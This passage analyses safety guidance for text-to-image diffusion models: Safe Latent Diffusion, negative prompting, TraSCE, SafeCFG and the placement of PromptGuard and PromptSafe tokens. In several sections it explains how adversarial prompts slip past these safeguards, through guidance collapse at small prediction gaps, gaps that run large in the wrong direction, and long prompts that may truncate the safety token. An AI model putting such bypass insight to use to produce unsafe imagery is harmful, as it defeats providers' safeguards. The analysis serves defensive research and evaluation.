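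A provider could give the token a separate scale by having the denoiser make a third prediction, from the user's prompt without the token, and multiplying the two differences by different numbers. PromptGuard would then lose most of its speed advantage. The token's strength also depends on keeping it out of the empty prompt. If the provider added it there too, and it had about the same effect with and without the user's words, most of that effect would cancel in the difference. The token's effect would then count only once, while the user's words would still be multiplied by $s$.

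### Safe Latent Diffusion's separate scale

In Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), the third prediction, $\epsilon_n$, comes from the list of unsafe subjects, and the sampler subtracts a safety term $\gamma$:

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\varnothing+s(\epsilon_p-\epsilon_\varnothing-\gamma),\qquad \gamma=\mu\,(\epsilon_n-\epsilon_\varnothing)$$

The factor $\mu$ has a separate value for each number in the latent:

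$$\mu=\begin{cases}\min\left(1,\ s_S\,|\epsilon_p-\epsilon_n|\right)&\text{if }\epsilon_p-\epsilon_n<\kappa\\[2pt]0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $s_S$ is the safety scale and $\kappa$ is a threshold. Schramowski and colleagues print "max" where this formula has "min", in both their equation and their pseudo-code. That looks like a mistake, because they also write that they clip the factor and that a larger $s_S$ only sets more values to 1.

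In the software that implements the method, described in Hugging Face's *Safe Stable Diffusion*, the guidance scale defaults to 7.5 and the safety scale to 1,000. Because of the clipping, the safety scale in practice mostly sets how far the two predictions must differ for the factor to reach its ceiling of 1, so these defaults don't make safety count for over a hundred times as much as the prompt. With $s_S=1000$, the factor reaches its ceiling at a difference of 0.001, and raising $s_S$ to 5,000 only lowers that point to 0.0002.

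The other settings matter more. The paper suggests four presets:

| Preset | Steps before safety guidance starts | Safety scale $s_S$ | Threshold $\kappa$ | Momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 15 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Medium | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.3 |
| Strong | 7 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 0.5 |
| Max | 0 | 5,000 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The delayed start keeps the overall composition close to what the user asked for. With the medium preset and 50 denoising steps, only the user's prompt guides the first ten steps. The threshold decides which numbers in the latent the safety term applies to. Schramowski and colleagues want it to select those where the prompt leads towards unsafe content, but the formula tests only whether $\epsilon_p$ exceeds $\epsilon_n$ by less than $\kappa$. There is no obvious reason why unsafe content should always fall on one side of that threshold. A threshold of 1.0 avoids the problem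 by including nearly every number, which may explain much of the max preset's greater effect.

Momentum adds a fraction of the running average of past safety terms to the current one. If the safety difference stayed constant, a momentum of 0.5 would eventually double $\gamma$. Momentum is therefore the only setting that can push the safety term above the limit set by clipping.

Because $\gamma$ is inside the bracket, the guidance scale $s$ multiplies it too, so a user can't weaken the safety term relative to the prompt by raising $s$. Shin and colleagues write SLD with the safety term outside the bracket. If $\mu$ had the same ceiling of 1 in that version, the prompt would be weighted 7.5 times as heavily as the safety text at the default scale, and 20 times as heavily at $s=20$. Reimplementing SLD from their later formula would therefore require a larger $\mu$ to match the original.

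### Guidance collapse

Standard negative prompting needs only two predictions. It puts the negative prompt in both places where classifier-free guidance has the empty one:

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_n+s(\epsilon_p-\epsilon_n)$$

The sampler starts from the prediction for the unwanted content and moves away from it, towards the user's prompt and beyond. This works as long as the user's prompt lies in a different direction. Jain, Shibuya and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression*, examined what happens when it doesn't. They define the alignment gap as $\delta=\lVert\epsilon_p-\epsilon_n\rVert$, the distance between the two predictions. Subtracting $\epsilon_n$ from both sides of the rule and taking lengths gives

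$$\lVert\hat\epsilon-\epsilon_n\rVert=s\,\delta$$

The left side is the repulsion, or how far guidance has moved the prediction from the unwanted one. If the user's prompt and the negative prompt yield the same prediction, $\delta$ is zero and so is the repulsion, whatever the value of $s$. The sampler then follows $\epsilon_n$ and generates the content the provider wanted to avoid. Jain and colleagues call this guidance collapse. It can happen even if the prompts share no words, because $\delta$ compares the denoiser's predictions, not the text.

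To test whether attacks produce small gaps, they measured $\delta$ at every denoising step for harmless prompts and for adversarial ones from Ring-A-Bell, a published test set aimed at nudity. The adversarial prompts had smaller gaps throughout, and the gap fell below 1.0 with probability 0.39, compared with 0.10 for harmless prompts. Stable Diffusion 1.4's latent holds 16,384 numbers, and random noise of that size has a length of about 128. If $\delta$ is measured over the whole latent, as its definition suggests, a gap of 1.0 is less than 1% of that length.

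This is good evidence that the gap shrinks under attack, though complete collapse is the extreme case, since 61% of the adversarial measurements were still at or above 1.0. The comparison also leaves out plainly worded requests for nudity, which should produce small gaps too because they ask for exactly what the negative prompt describes. Collapse may therefore depend less on clever wording than on how closely a request matches the text meant to block it.

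Jain and colleagues' method, TraSCE, begins by changing the starting point:

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\varnothing+s(\epsilon_p-\epsilon_n)$$

Under the anchored rule, the difference still vanishes as $\delta$ shrinks, but the prediction for the empty prompt remains. Jain and colleagues credit the rule to earlier work that used it to combine several prompts in one picture. SLD reduces to the same rule when $\mu$ is 1 everywhere and there is no momentum, because the two $\epsilon_\varnothing$ terms inside its bracket cancel. This helps explain why Schramowski and colleagues found that their max preset often behaved like a negative prompt. The anchored and standard rules differ only by $\epsilon_n-\epsilon_\varnothing$, which $s$ doesn't multiply, so they give similar results unless $\delta$ is small.

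### A worked example with two numbers

Suppose a prediction consists of two numbers, the amount of ordinary scene content and the amount of unsafe content. The empty prompt gives (0, 0) and the negative prompt gives (0, 1). The table shows the guided prediction for three user prompts at two guidance scales.

| User's prompt | $s$ | No safeguard | Standard negative prompt | Anchored at the empty prompt |
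|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.05, 1) | 7.5 | (0.375, 7.5) | (0.375, 1) | (0.375, 0) |
| (0.05, 1) | 20 | (1, 20) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| (0.05, 1.2) | 7.5 | (0.375, 9) | (0.375, 2.5) | (0.375, 1.5) |
| (0.05, 1.2) | 20 | (1, 24) | (1, 5) | (1, 4) |
| (1, 0) | 7.5 | (7.5, 0) | (7.5, −6.5) | (7.5, −7.5) |
| (1, 0) | 20 | (20, 0) | (20, −19) | (20, −20) |

The first prompt and the negative prompt have the same unsafe content, so the 0.05 gap between them comes entirely from the scene. Under the standard rule, a higher $s$ therefore adds more scenery and leaves the unsafe content at 1. Anchoring removes the unsafe content. Even the collapsed safeguard limits it, since guidance would otherwise have multiplied it to 7.5 or 20.

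The second prompt contains slightly more unsafe content than the negative prompt. For this prompt, a higher scale increases the unsafe part under both rules, from 2.5 to 5 with standard negative prompting and from 1.5 to 4 with anchoring. Anchoring subtracts 1 in each case, a fixed amount that matters less as $s$ grows.

If $u$ is the unsafe content in the user's prediction, the standard rule gives $1+s(u-1)$ and the anchored rule gives $s(u-1)$. Anchoring lets unsafe content through only when $u$ is above 1, meaning that the user's prompt calls for more of it than the negative prompt does. The standard rule lets it through at lower values, whenever $u>1-1/s$, which is about 0.87 at $s=7.5$ and 0.95 at $s=20$. Raising the scale from 7.5 to 20 therefore helps with prompts between those two values. At $u=0.9$, the standard rule gives 0.25 at the lower scale and −1 at the higher one. When $u$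 is above 1, however, a higher scale increases the unsafe content under both rules, and an attacker has reason to look for such prompts. In Jain and colleagues' test of standard negative prompting, attacks succeeded more often at a scale of 20 than at 7.5.

SLD can do worse than either rule in this example. With the medium preset, it switches off for any number where the user's prediction exceeds the negative prediction by 0.01 or more, so the second prompt's unsafe content would get the full 9 at $s=7.5$. With the max preset, ignoring momentum, the result is 1.5, as with anchoring. This example is limited evidence about real models, because no single number in a real latent represents unsafe content.

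### Steering towards the empty prompt

TraSCE has a second component to deal with what anchoring leaves, such as the 1.5 in the example. At each step it shifts the latent itself, in whichever direction brings the predictions for the user's prompt and the negative prompt closer together:

$$z_t\leftarrow z_t-\rho\,\nabla_{z_t}L,\qquad L=-\exp\left(-\frac{\delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $\rho$ sets the size of the shift and $\sigma$ sets the range of gaps over which it acts. With anchoring, a gap of zero gives the prediction for the empty prompt, so shrinking the gap is a reasonable way to handle a suspicious request, even though a small gap defeats standard negative prompting. If a shift halved the difference between (0.05, 1.2) and (0, 1), the unsafe part at $s=7.5$ would fall from 1.5 to 0.75.

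The exponential keeps the step from interfering with most harmless prompts. Differentiating $L$ gives

$$\nabla_{z_t}L=\frac{\delta}{\sigma^2}\exp\left(-\frac{\delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\nabla_{z_t}\delta$$

Jain and colleagues used $\sigma=1$ for nudity. At that value, the factor in front of $\nabla_{z_t}\delta$ is 0.61 at a gap of 1, 0.27 at 2 and 0.03 at 3. The factor also falls to zero as the gap closes, so steering is strongest at intermediate gaps and stops once nothing is left to remove. They also tried a hard switch at a fixed gap, but found it sensitive to the choice of threshold.

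The shift doesn't reduce the gap until the next denoising step, because TraSCE's algorithm computes all three predictions before moving the latent and doesn't recompute them afterwards. The computation is also slow. On one graphics card, an image took 5.45 seconds with standard negative prompting, 6.80 with anchoring and 14.29 with anchoring and steering.

The equations still allow a prompt to get around the step. A prompt that yields (0.05, 3) has a gap of about 2, where steering has lost more than half its strength, and anchoring alone would still leave 15 units of unsafe content at $s=7.5$. A prompt can therefore override the safety conditioning when the gap is small or when it is large in the wrong direction. It is hard to tell from the equations how often real prompts go that far beyond a negative prompt like the one in the paper, which lists eight terms for nudity.

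One of Jain and colleagues' results doesn't fit their explanation very well. The steering step also reduced successful attacks when they kept the standard rule, where a smaller gap should have brought the image closer to the unwanted content. Perhaps shifting the latent disrupts these prompts for another reason too.

### Why a constant push is a poor fit

The last prompt in the table, (1, 0), has no unsafe content, yet both negative-prompting rules push the unsafe part far below zero. In a real model, that push can distort a harmless picture. *SafeCFG* (Pan, Zha and colleagues, 2024) criticizes negative guidance in general for applying the same strength to every concept, clean or not.

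Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models*, argue that a constant scale gets the strength the wrong way round. Repulsion should be greatest when the image is close to the unwanted content and should disappear when it is far away. They start from the distribution that a provider presumably wants, $p(z)\,(1-p(n\mid z))$, where $p(n\mid z)$ is the probability that the image in progress shows the unwanted content $n$. Taking the gradient of its logarithm gives a rule with a variable scale:

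$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\varnothing-s_0\,\frac{p(n\mid z)}{1-p(n\mid z)}\,(\epsilon_n-\epsilon_\varnothing)$$

With a constant $s_0$ of 1, the scale is 0.01 when the probability is 1%, 1 when it is 50% and 9 when it is 90%. The method updates its probability estimate at each denoising step. In Stable Diffusion, the scale fell to zero when the negative prompt was unrelated to the user's prompt. The method is attractive for safety because the push depends on what is appearing in the image as well as on what the user typed. But if the model doesn't detect the unwanted content as it forms, the estimate stays low and the push stays weak.

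Pan and colleagues change the reference prediction instead. They observe that with ordinary guidance, a harmful prompt often produces more harmful images as the scale $s$ increases. SafeCFG replaces the empty prompt's text vectors with the output of a small network that processes the user's text. For a harmless prompt, the network is trained to match the empty prompt's vectors, so guidance works as usual. For a harmful prompt, the aim is to reverse the sign of the difference that guidance amplifies, so that raising $s$ moves the image away from the request. A provider would want this, but it works only if the network identifies the prompt as harmful, so the user's wording can still affect whether the safeguard works.

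### From one step to a whole image

These equations describe a single denoising step, but each step changes the latent used in the next. A higher guidance scale therefore multiplies the current difference and also changes later values of $\epsilon_p$, $\epsilon_n$ and $\epsilon_\varnothing$, in ways the equations don't predict. Koulischer and colleagues cite work suggesting that much of an image's content is determined in a few brief periods. If so, even strong guidance could have little effect at the wrong time.

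The empty prompt doesn't guarantee safety either. Its prediction still depends on the current image, even though it doesn't use the user's text, so if earlier steps have already formed an unsafe image, the denoiser may keep refining it. In the two-number example, $\epsilon_\varnothing$ would have moved from (0, 0) to a value that includes unsafe content, and anchoring would bring the prediction back to that value. SLD's delayed start carries a similar risk, though Schramowski and colleagues let momentum build up during the delay so that the safety term is stronger when it begins.

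A real latent also has 16,384 numbers rather than two. Unsafe content is spread over many of them and mixed with pose, lighting and everything else, so no simple test shows whether $u$ is above 1. Koulischer and colleagues showed that negative prompting fails completely on a one-dimensional problem with a known answer, but they similarly caution that the failure may be less severe in many dimensions.

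The equations don't determine how much a safety token changes the prediction, which is the most important quantity for safety tokens. That change, $\epsilon_{p+v}-\epsilon_p$, depends on how the text encoder mixes the token with the user's words.

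## What the text encoder implies about token position

PromptGuard puts its safety token after the user's words, and PromptSafe puts its token before them. CLIP's text encoder passes information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so a safety token's position determines which of the vectors that reach the denoiser it can change.

### The causal mask

The text encoder works on a row of 77 positions. A start marker takes the first, the prompt's tokens follow, and an end-of-text token marks the end of the prompt. The remaining positions hold padding, which consists of more copies of the end-of-text token, as Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *STEDiff*.

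In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the row passes through 12 layers. In each layer, attention mixes information from other positions into every vector. For position $i$, the mixture is

$$h_i=\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}V_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(Q_i\cdot K_j/\sqrt d)}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(Q_i\cdot K_m/\sqrt d)}$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are queries, keys and values, as in the denoiser's cross-attention, but all three now come from the text. The causal mask stops both sums at $i$, so later positions contribute nothing. Since no single layer passes information backwards, a stack of 12 doesn't either. If two rows are identical up to position $i$, the encoder's outputs are too, whatever comes afterwards.

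Many language models also have a padding mask, which keeps filler tokens out of the rest of the computation. Yu, Luo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that CLIP's text encoder has no such mask. The padding vectors therefore pick up meaning from the words before them, and the denoiser receives them with the other token vectors.

### One prompt with the token in each place

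The prompt "a woman on a beach" has five tokens. Without a safeguard, the start marker is at position 0, the words are at positions 1 to 5, the end-of-text token is at position 6, and 70 padding tokens fill the rest. PromptGuard and PromptSafe each add four safety vectors. The table shows what happens if those vectors enter before the encoder runs.

| Part of the row | Safety vectors at the end | Safety vectors at the front |
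|---|---|---|
| Start marker | Position 0, unchanged | Position 0, unchanged |
| The five words | Positions 1–5, unchanged | Positions 5–9, all changed |
| Safety vectors | Positions 6–9, output depends on the prompt | Positions 1–4, output doesn't depend on the words |
| End-of-text token | Position 10, changed | Position 10, changed |
| Padding | Positions 11–76, changed | Positions 11–76, changed |

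If the safety vectors are at the end, the denoiser receives exactly the same vector for "woman" as it would with no safeguard. Putting them at the front changes that vector, because the word now draws on the safety vectors through attention and sits four positions later, where the encoder adds a different position vector. The original meaning can still survive, because each layer adds to a word's vector instead of replacing it.

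The placements also differ in how the user's words affect the safeguard. At the end, the words influence the safety vectors, but the safety vectors can't influence the words. At the front it is the other way round. Each placement has an advantage for the provider. A token at the end can respond to what the user asked for, because its output varies with the prompt even though its input is fixed. A token at the front can't respond in that way, but no wording can alter its output either. (PromptSafe's gate does change the strength of its vectors with the prompt, but it does so before the encoder runs.)

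Information also flows only one way among the safety vectors. Yuan and colleagues tested PromptGuard with a fifth vector, for self-harm, after the original four. Because of the causal mask, the new vector left the outputs of the other four unchanged and affected only the end-of-text token and the padding. The unsafe ratio on self-harm prompts fell from 14.50% to 10.33%. This fits their claim that new categories are easy to add, which they credit to blending, although the blending runs in only one direction.

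### Which vectors the image depends on

A token added at the end of a prompt can change the encoded vectors of the end-of-text token and the padding, but not those of the words before it, so its effect on the image depends on how much the denoiser relies on each set of vectors. Yi, Li and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, using 3,000 pairs of prompts in Stable Diffusion 1.5. They kept the word vectors of one prompt, such as "a blue bird", and replaced its end-of-text and padding vectors with those of the other, such as "a brown chair".

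The images mostly followed the prompt that supplied the end-of-text token and padding. Their average CLIP score was 0.276 against that prompt and 0.236 against the one that supplied the words. The objects usually came from the end-of-text vectors, while some attributes, such as colour, came from the words.

In a second experiment, Yi and colleagues replaced one part of the row with zeros. They scored the images with CLIP and with BLIP-VQA, which measures the probability that a vision-language model answers "yes" when asked whether the image shows each thing in the prompt.

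| Vectors the denoiser received | CLIP score | BLIP-VQA |
|---|---|---|
| Words, end-of-text token and padding | 0.311 | 0.900 |
| End-of-text token and padding only | 0.300 | 0.747 |
| Words only | 0.241 | 0.539 |

The end-of-text vectors alone nearly matched the full prompt on CLIP score, while the words alone did much worse. Measured by BLIP-VQA, though, the words alone still conveyed a good part of the request.

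Yi and colleagues always treated the end-of-text token and its padding as a group, so their results don't show how much of the effect comes from the token itself. *Padding Tone* (2025) separates the two by replacing chosen vectors with vectors from a padding-only row, which carry nothing from the prompt. When only the end-of-text token's vector was kept, images from Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) had a CLIP score of 0.30, compared with 0.34 for the full row. In Stable Diffusion 2, the scores were 0.31 and 0.33. Both models made practically no use of the padding. The end-of-text token probably matters because CLIP's training matches images with captions through that token's vector, so the encoder learns to gather the caption's meaning there.

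Zhang and colleagues likewise found that a single end-of-text token was enough to produce an image similar to the one from the full prompt. They also found that padding vectors differ more from the first end-of-text vector the further along the row they are, and that this difference grows faster when the prompt is complex.

Yu and colleagues' findings seem to conflict with these. When they masked parts of the row, hiding the words changed the image greatly, while hiding an equal number of padding vectors had a negligible effect. The method partly explains the conflict, because hiding five of 70 similar padding vectors leaves 65 in place. Some conflict remains, because when they combined the words of one prompt with the padding of another, the content followed the words and only the style followed the padding. They may have counted the first end-of-text token with the words, which would explain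 much of the difference. Yi and colleagues' result has firmer support, since they scored thousands of images with three metrics, while Yu and colleagues rely more on example pictures.

A safety token also benefits from timing, because it is part of the text from the first denoising step, whereas in Safe Latent Diffusion's medium preset only the user's prompt guides the first ten steps. Yi and colleagues found that the end-of-text vectors have their effect in the first few steps, when the overall shapes form. Images still closely followed the second prompt when its end-of-text vectors were present only near the start. The prompt as a whole also had its effect early. Removing it for the last 20 of 50 steps gave images with a CLIP similarity of 0.996 to the normal ones. With the prompt present for only the first ten steps, the similarity was 0.838, compared with 0.539 with no prompt.

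### What the user's words can still do

These results favour a token at the end, since it can alter the vector that matters most. The case against it is that the denoiser still receives the user's words intact. In its cross-attention, the weights $a_i$ and $a_j$ of any two words, for an image location with query $Q$, have the ratio

$$\frac{a_i}{a_j}=\exp\left(\frac{Q\cdot(K_i-K_j)}{\sqrt d}\right)$$

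A safety token at the end of the prompt doesn't change the keys of the unsafe word or the harmless words before it, so for a given query the ratio of their attention weights stays the same. If the safety vectors receive attention, the unsafe word loses weight only in the same proportion as the harmless ones. The words' values, which carry their content, don't change either. The token can still have an indirect effect, because it changes the image in progress and therefore the queries in later layers and steps.

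Yi and colleagues found that the start marker takes more than 90% of the attention on average, which leaves less than 10% for everything else, including the prompt's words and the safety token. The start marker comes first, so it carries no information about the prompt, and neither placement of the safety token can change it.

Within that tenth, content seems to matter more than attention. When Yi and colleagues swapped only the keys of the end-of-text vectors between prompts, the images still matched the original prompt better, with a CLIP score of 0.313 for the original and 0.188 for the other. When they swapped only the values, the scores were 0.254 and 0.263. A safety token at the end therefore probably works mainly by changing the content of the end-of-text vectors, and less by drawing attention away from the words.

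When only the keys were swapped, the unrelated prompt scored 0.24 on BLIP-VQA, which gives a rough baseline for the full swap. In the full swap, the prompt that supplied only the words scored 0.33, and the one that supplied the end-of-text vectors scored 0.44. If a safety token completely replaced the meaning of the end-of-text vectors, the user's words would similarly lose most of their effect but not all of it.

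A single word can also have more effect than the averages suggest. Yu and colleagues encoded "a photo of a dog" and replaced only the vector for "dog" with the vector for "cat" from a matching prompt. The end-of-text token still encoded a dog, yet the image showed a cat against the same background. They also made a toy rabbit more or less fluffy by scaling the vector for "fluffy".

Yi and colleagues suggest that the end-of-text vectors fix the overall shape early and the words then add whatever fits it, which could explain both results. A bird doesn't fit a chair's outline, so the bird disappears, though its colour can remain. A cat roughly fits a dog's outline. If this is right, a safety token at the end might not prevent nudity, because a clothed person and a naked one have much the same outline and the intact words could still supply the nudity. Violence that depends on a different arrangement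 of figures might be easier to suppress.

PromptGuard still works well on ordinary requests, which limits that argument. On plainly worded sexual prompts, Yuan and colleagues measured an unsafe ratio of 71.17% without the token and 1.50% with it. The user's word vectors were the same in both cases, so the token can strongly suppress unsafe content without changing them, at least when nobody is trying to get around it. This may be partly because training adjusts the safety vectors against the whole denoiser, which can make them counteract words they can't change. Yi and colleagues' swapped vectors came from unrelated prompts and had no such training.

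Yi and colleagues repeated the word part of their mixed prompts to fill more of the row, leaving fewer end-of-text vectors. The images then moved towards the prompt that supplied the words. A safety token at the end might similarly lose influence as prompts get longer, though *Padding Tone*'s results suggest that the effect would be smaller in models that ignore padding.

### Whether the end-of-text token reveals an unsafe prompt

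For a token at the end of the sequence to respond to unsafe requests without affecting harmless ones, the information that separates them has to be available there. *SafeGuider* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025) provides good evidence that it is. The paper examined attention inside the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and found that the end-of-text token draws on every token of the prompt in all 12 layers. It did this more than any other token in 100% of the prompts tested, both harmless and adversarial.

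They then compared the end-of-text vectors of harmless captions with those of two kinds of adversarial prompt. One kind replaces explicit terms with euphemisms or indirect descriptions, and the other contains strings of symbols and word fragments that make little sense to a person. They measured the distance using maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero when two sets of vectors have the same distribution. The distance from the harmless captions was 0.496 for the euphemistic prompts and 0.993 for the garbled ones.

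SafeGuider uses this in a small three-layer classifier that classifies a prompt from its end-of-text vector alone. Qi and colleagues trained it on about 80% of a set of 19,860 such vectors. If the classifier labels a prompt unsafe, the system searches for a subset of the prompt's tokens that scores as safe and keeps much of the meaning. The highest attack success rate that Qi and colleagues report is 5.48%.

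It is less clear that the distances measure harm. The two kinds of adversarial prompt were 1.000 apart, further from each other than either was from the harmless captions, although both ask for unsafe content. The measure must therefore also reflect style, and garbled text is easy to tell from a caption whatever it asks for. The three sets also came from different datasets. Qi and colleagues included some harmless prompts with sensitive words, such as one about bridesmaid dresses in "nude tones", which makes the task less trivial. The euphemistic prompts are the more relevant test for a safeguard, and they were much closer to the harmless ones.

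PromptGuard's token also can't make full use of this information. It has access to the same words as the end-of-text token, but it is a fixed input to a frozen encoder. Its training included no adversarial prompts, while SafeGuider's classifier was trained on thousands of them.

### Early text and long prompts

Text at the start of a prompt also has an advantage because CLIP gives it more weight. In *CLIP Is Shortsighted*, Lavoie, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) used CLIP and similar models to match photographs with detailed captions, keeping only the first two sentences of each caption to fit the token limit. Accuracy fell for every model when they put copies of "This is a photo." in front, although the captions still contained the same information. Swapping the two sentences also reduced accuracy.

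The bias persisted in Long-CLIP, a version fine-tuned on long captions. Moving the opening sentence to fourth place lowered accuracy by 9.7%, and removing it lowered accuracy by 17.1%. Long-CLIP's output token attended most to early tokens, and its attention declined steadily after about the first ten positions.

This suggests that a safety token at the front would influence the end-of-text token more than a safety token at the end of a long prompt would. A front token also always occupies the same position, while a token at the end moves with the length of the prompt. It starts at position 6 after the five-word prompt above and would start at position 61 after a 60-token prompt. A drawback of front placement is that it pushes the user's words later, even in harmless prompts. Four safety vectors occupy slightly fewer positions than one copy of the filler sentence, so the effect of the shift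 alone should be modest.

However, these tests involved only matching, not image generation. They also used ordinary sentences as captions, whereas a safety token is a vector that training can adjust until it attracts attention from a late position. The early-text bias may therefore make a safety token at the end of the prompt harder to train without making it weaker once trained.

A very long prompt could remove the safeguard, depending on whether the provider's software shortens the text before or after adding the safety vectors. The start marker and the end-of-text token take two of the 77 positions, and PromptGuard's four vectors take four more, which leaves 71 for the user. Lavoie and colleagues put the 77-token limit at about three or four sentences. If the software adds the safety vectors first and then cuts the excess from the end, it removes the safeguard before any of the user's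 words. If it shortens the user's text to 71 tokens first, the safeguard stays in place. Yuan and colleagues describe adding the token to the input and then looking up the vectors, which is compatible with either order.

Cutting a long prompt from the end would never remove a token at the front. A provider that prefers to put the token at the end must deliberately reserve the last positions to get the same protection. Ordinary benchmarks wouldn't reveal a failure to do this, because their prompts are usually too short to be cut. Captions in COCO, which both PromptGuard and PromptSafe use for harmless prompts, average 13.5 tokens.

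### Why PromptGuard against PromptSafe doesn't settle it

A fair test of position would train the vectors twice, with the same data, loss, strength and model, and change only where they are placed. PromptGuard puts its vectors at the end and PromptSafe puts them at the front, but comparing the two methods may not isolate the effect of position. Jing and colleagues tested both on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and reported average unsafe ratios of 6.22% for PromptGuard and 2.36% for PromptSafe, though both had a ratio of 1.99% on sexual content.

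The gap is not evidence about position, because the two methods also differ in training data, losses and number of training steps, and only PromptSafe has a gate. The gate had a large effect in Jing and colleagues' tests. When they removed it and left the vectors at the front, the CLIP score dropped from 26.34 to 22.55 and the unsafe ratio rose. The higher unsafe ratio is odd, because the gate can only weaken the vectors or leave them at full strength, so removing it should have made the safeguard stronger.

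It is also unclear whether PromptSafe's vectors have a position. If they enter after the text encoder, as one of its formulas indicates, they leave even the end-of-text token unchanged. Placing them in front of the prompt then has no effect on the denoiser, because cross-attention gives the same result whatever the order of the text vectors.

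## What happens when safety strength is turned up

The strength of a safeguard can refer to several numbers. The training weight λ is used only when a developer trains a safety token. The guidance scale *s* and the scale of a negative prompt act at every denoising step, and each level of Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) changes several settings together. Researchers have varied most of these on Stable Diffusion 1.4, usually measuring safety on unsafe prompts and side effects on harmless COCO captions.

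### The training weight of a safety token

Yuan and colleagues trained PromptGuard's vectors at seven values of λ, for 1,000 steps each, and tested each vector on its own category. The table gives the unsafe ratio in percent and, for the sexual-content vector, the CLIP score on harmless prompts.

| λ | Sexual | CLIP score (sexual) | Violent | Political | Disturbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No token | 71.17 | 26.52 | 30.00 | 36.17 | 19.50 |
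| 0.1 | 38.5 | 26.27 | 30.0 | 26.5 | 11.0 |
| 0.2 | 20.0 | 26.33 | 28.5 | 12.5 | 13.0 |
| 0.3 | 18.5 | 26.06 | 27.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
| 0.4 | 12.0 | 26.33 | 22.0 | 7.0 | 11.5 |
| 0.5 | 30.5 | 26.42 | 25.0 | 9.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.6 | 9.0 | 25.13 | 13.5 | 16.0 | 21.0 |
| 0.7 | 3.5 | 23.84 | 19.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 |

A higher λ generally improves safety and lowers the CLIP score, but none of the four curves is smooth. The unsafe ratio for sexual content jumps from 12.0% to 30.5% at λ = 0.5. For disturbing content, it reaches 21.0% at λ = 0.6, slightly higher than with no token.

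Training is a more likely cause of the largest jumps than chance differences between images. All the swept ratios are multiples of 0.5%, which suggests about 200 images per setting, so the number of unsafe images for sexual content would have jumped from 24 to 61. Ordinary variation between training runs seems a more plausible explanation than a problem specific to λ = 0.5. At that value, the push away from the unsafe image and the pull towards the safe one have equal weight, so they may largely cancel for everything the two images share, but disturbing content had one of its best results there. Yuan and colleagues give a single figure per setting, with no repeated runs.

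The CLIP scores support this. The sexual-content vector trained at λ = 0.5 had the highest CLIP score in its sweep but poor safety, which suggests that it had little effect on any image. Similarly, at 0.7 the violent-content vector's unsafe ratio rose from 13.5% to 19.0% while its CLIP score recovered from 24.98 to 26.00. So λ seems to control a token's strength only loosely, and a provider would do better to train and test several vectors than to rely on a particular value. Yuan and colleagues conclude that values between 0.6 and 0.7 work best, but 0.6 was the worst value for disturbing content, and the vectors they combined used 0.2 to 0.5.

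Other ways of strengthening the token lowered the CLIP score less. Training the sexual-content vector for 3,000 steps instead of 1,000 cut its unsafe ratio from 12.0% to 2.5%, while its CLIP score fell only from 26.33 to 26.12. The ratio didn't fall steadily, though. It was 6.5% at 1,500 steps and 11.0% at 2,500. Combining the sexual-content vector with the other three also helped. On sexual prompts, the violence vector alone cut unsafe images to 21.50%, and all four vectors together cut them to 1.50%, with a CLIP score of 25.96. On political prompts, the combination made almost no difference, with 12.50% of images unsafe using the political vector alone and 12.17% using all four.

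Jing and colleagues ran a similar sweep for PromptSafe on sexual content.

| λ | Unsafe ratio (%) | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 66.5 | 26.33 |
| 0.2 | 15.0 | 25.96 |
| 0.3 | 12.5 | 25.20 |
| 0.4 | 8.0 | 24.54 |
| 0.5 | 10.0 | 24.45 |
| 0.6 | 7.0 | 24.37 |
| 0.7 | 6.0 | 24.23 |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 20.34 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 21.17 |

PromptSafe's curve is much smoother than PromptGuard's. The rise at 0.5 is only two percentage points, which could easily be chance. The curve may be smoother partly because the margin in PromptSafe's triplet loss limits the push in a way that PromptGuard's loss does not.

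The CLIP score of 24.23 at λ = 0.7 is well below the 26.30 that Jing and colleagues report for the complete system at the same λ. They probably ran the sweep without the gate, the classifier that weakens the token for harmless prompts.

### The levels of Safe Latent Diffusion

SLD has four presets, ranging from weak to max. Jain and colleagues compared three of them on 95 adversarial prompts from Ring-A-Bell, each 77 tokens long. In *SP-Guard*, Yu and Moon (2025) tested all four and averaged the results of four safety classifiers. The table shows the percentage of successful attacks or unsafe images, with FID as the measure of image quality.

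| Level | Ring-A-Bell, Jain and colleagues | FID | Ring-A-Bell, Yu and Moon | I2P, Yu and Moon | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 85.26 | 16.71 | 78.51 | 25.16 | 19.36 |
| Weak | – | – | 74.69 | 19.45 | 20.65 |
| Medium | 92.63 | 21.17 | 68.00 | 15.27 | 22.51 |
| Strong | 56.84 | 24.40 | 52.73 | 11.56 | 25.83 |
| Max | 23.16 | 28.75 | 33.83 | 9.97 | 33.85 |

In Jain and colleagues' comparison, 88 attacks succeeded at the medium level and 81 with no safeguard. The difference shrank to one prompt on the 38-token set and reversed on the 16-token set, so the results suggest that the medium level gave no protection against these prompts rather than that it made things worse. Jain and colleagues took the figures for SLD on Ring-A-Bell from the paper that introduced the prompts. Yu and Moon found an improvement at every level, on these prompts and on three other sets.

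SLD's max level still let many attacks through. Yu and Moon show images that changed a great deal at this level but contained the same kind of unsafe content. They attribute this to the cap on the safety term and to higher levels spreading that term across the whole picture instead of concentrating it on the unsafe part. They also found that the medium level was enough for some prompts while others needed max, so no single level suited them all.

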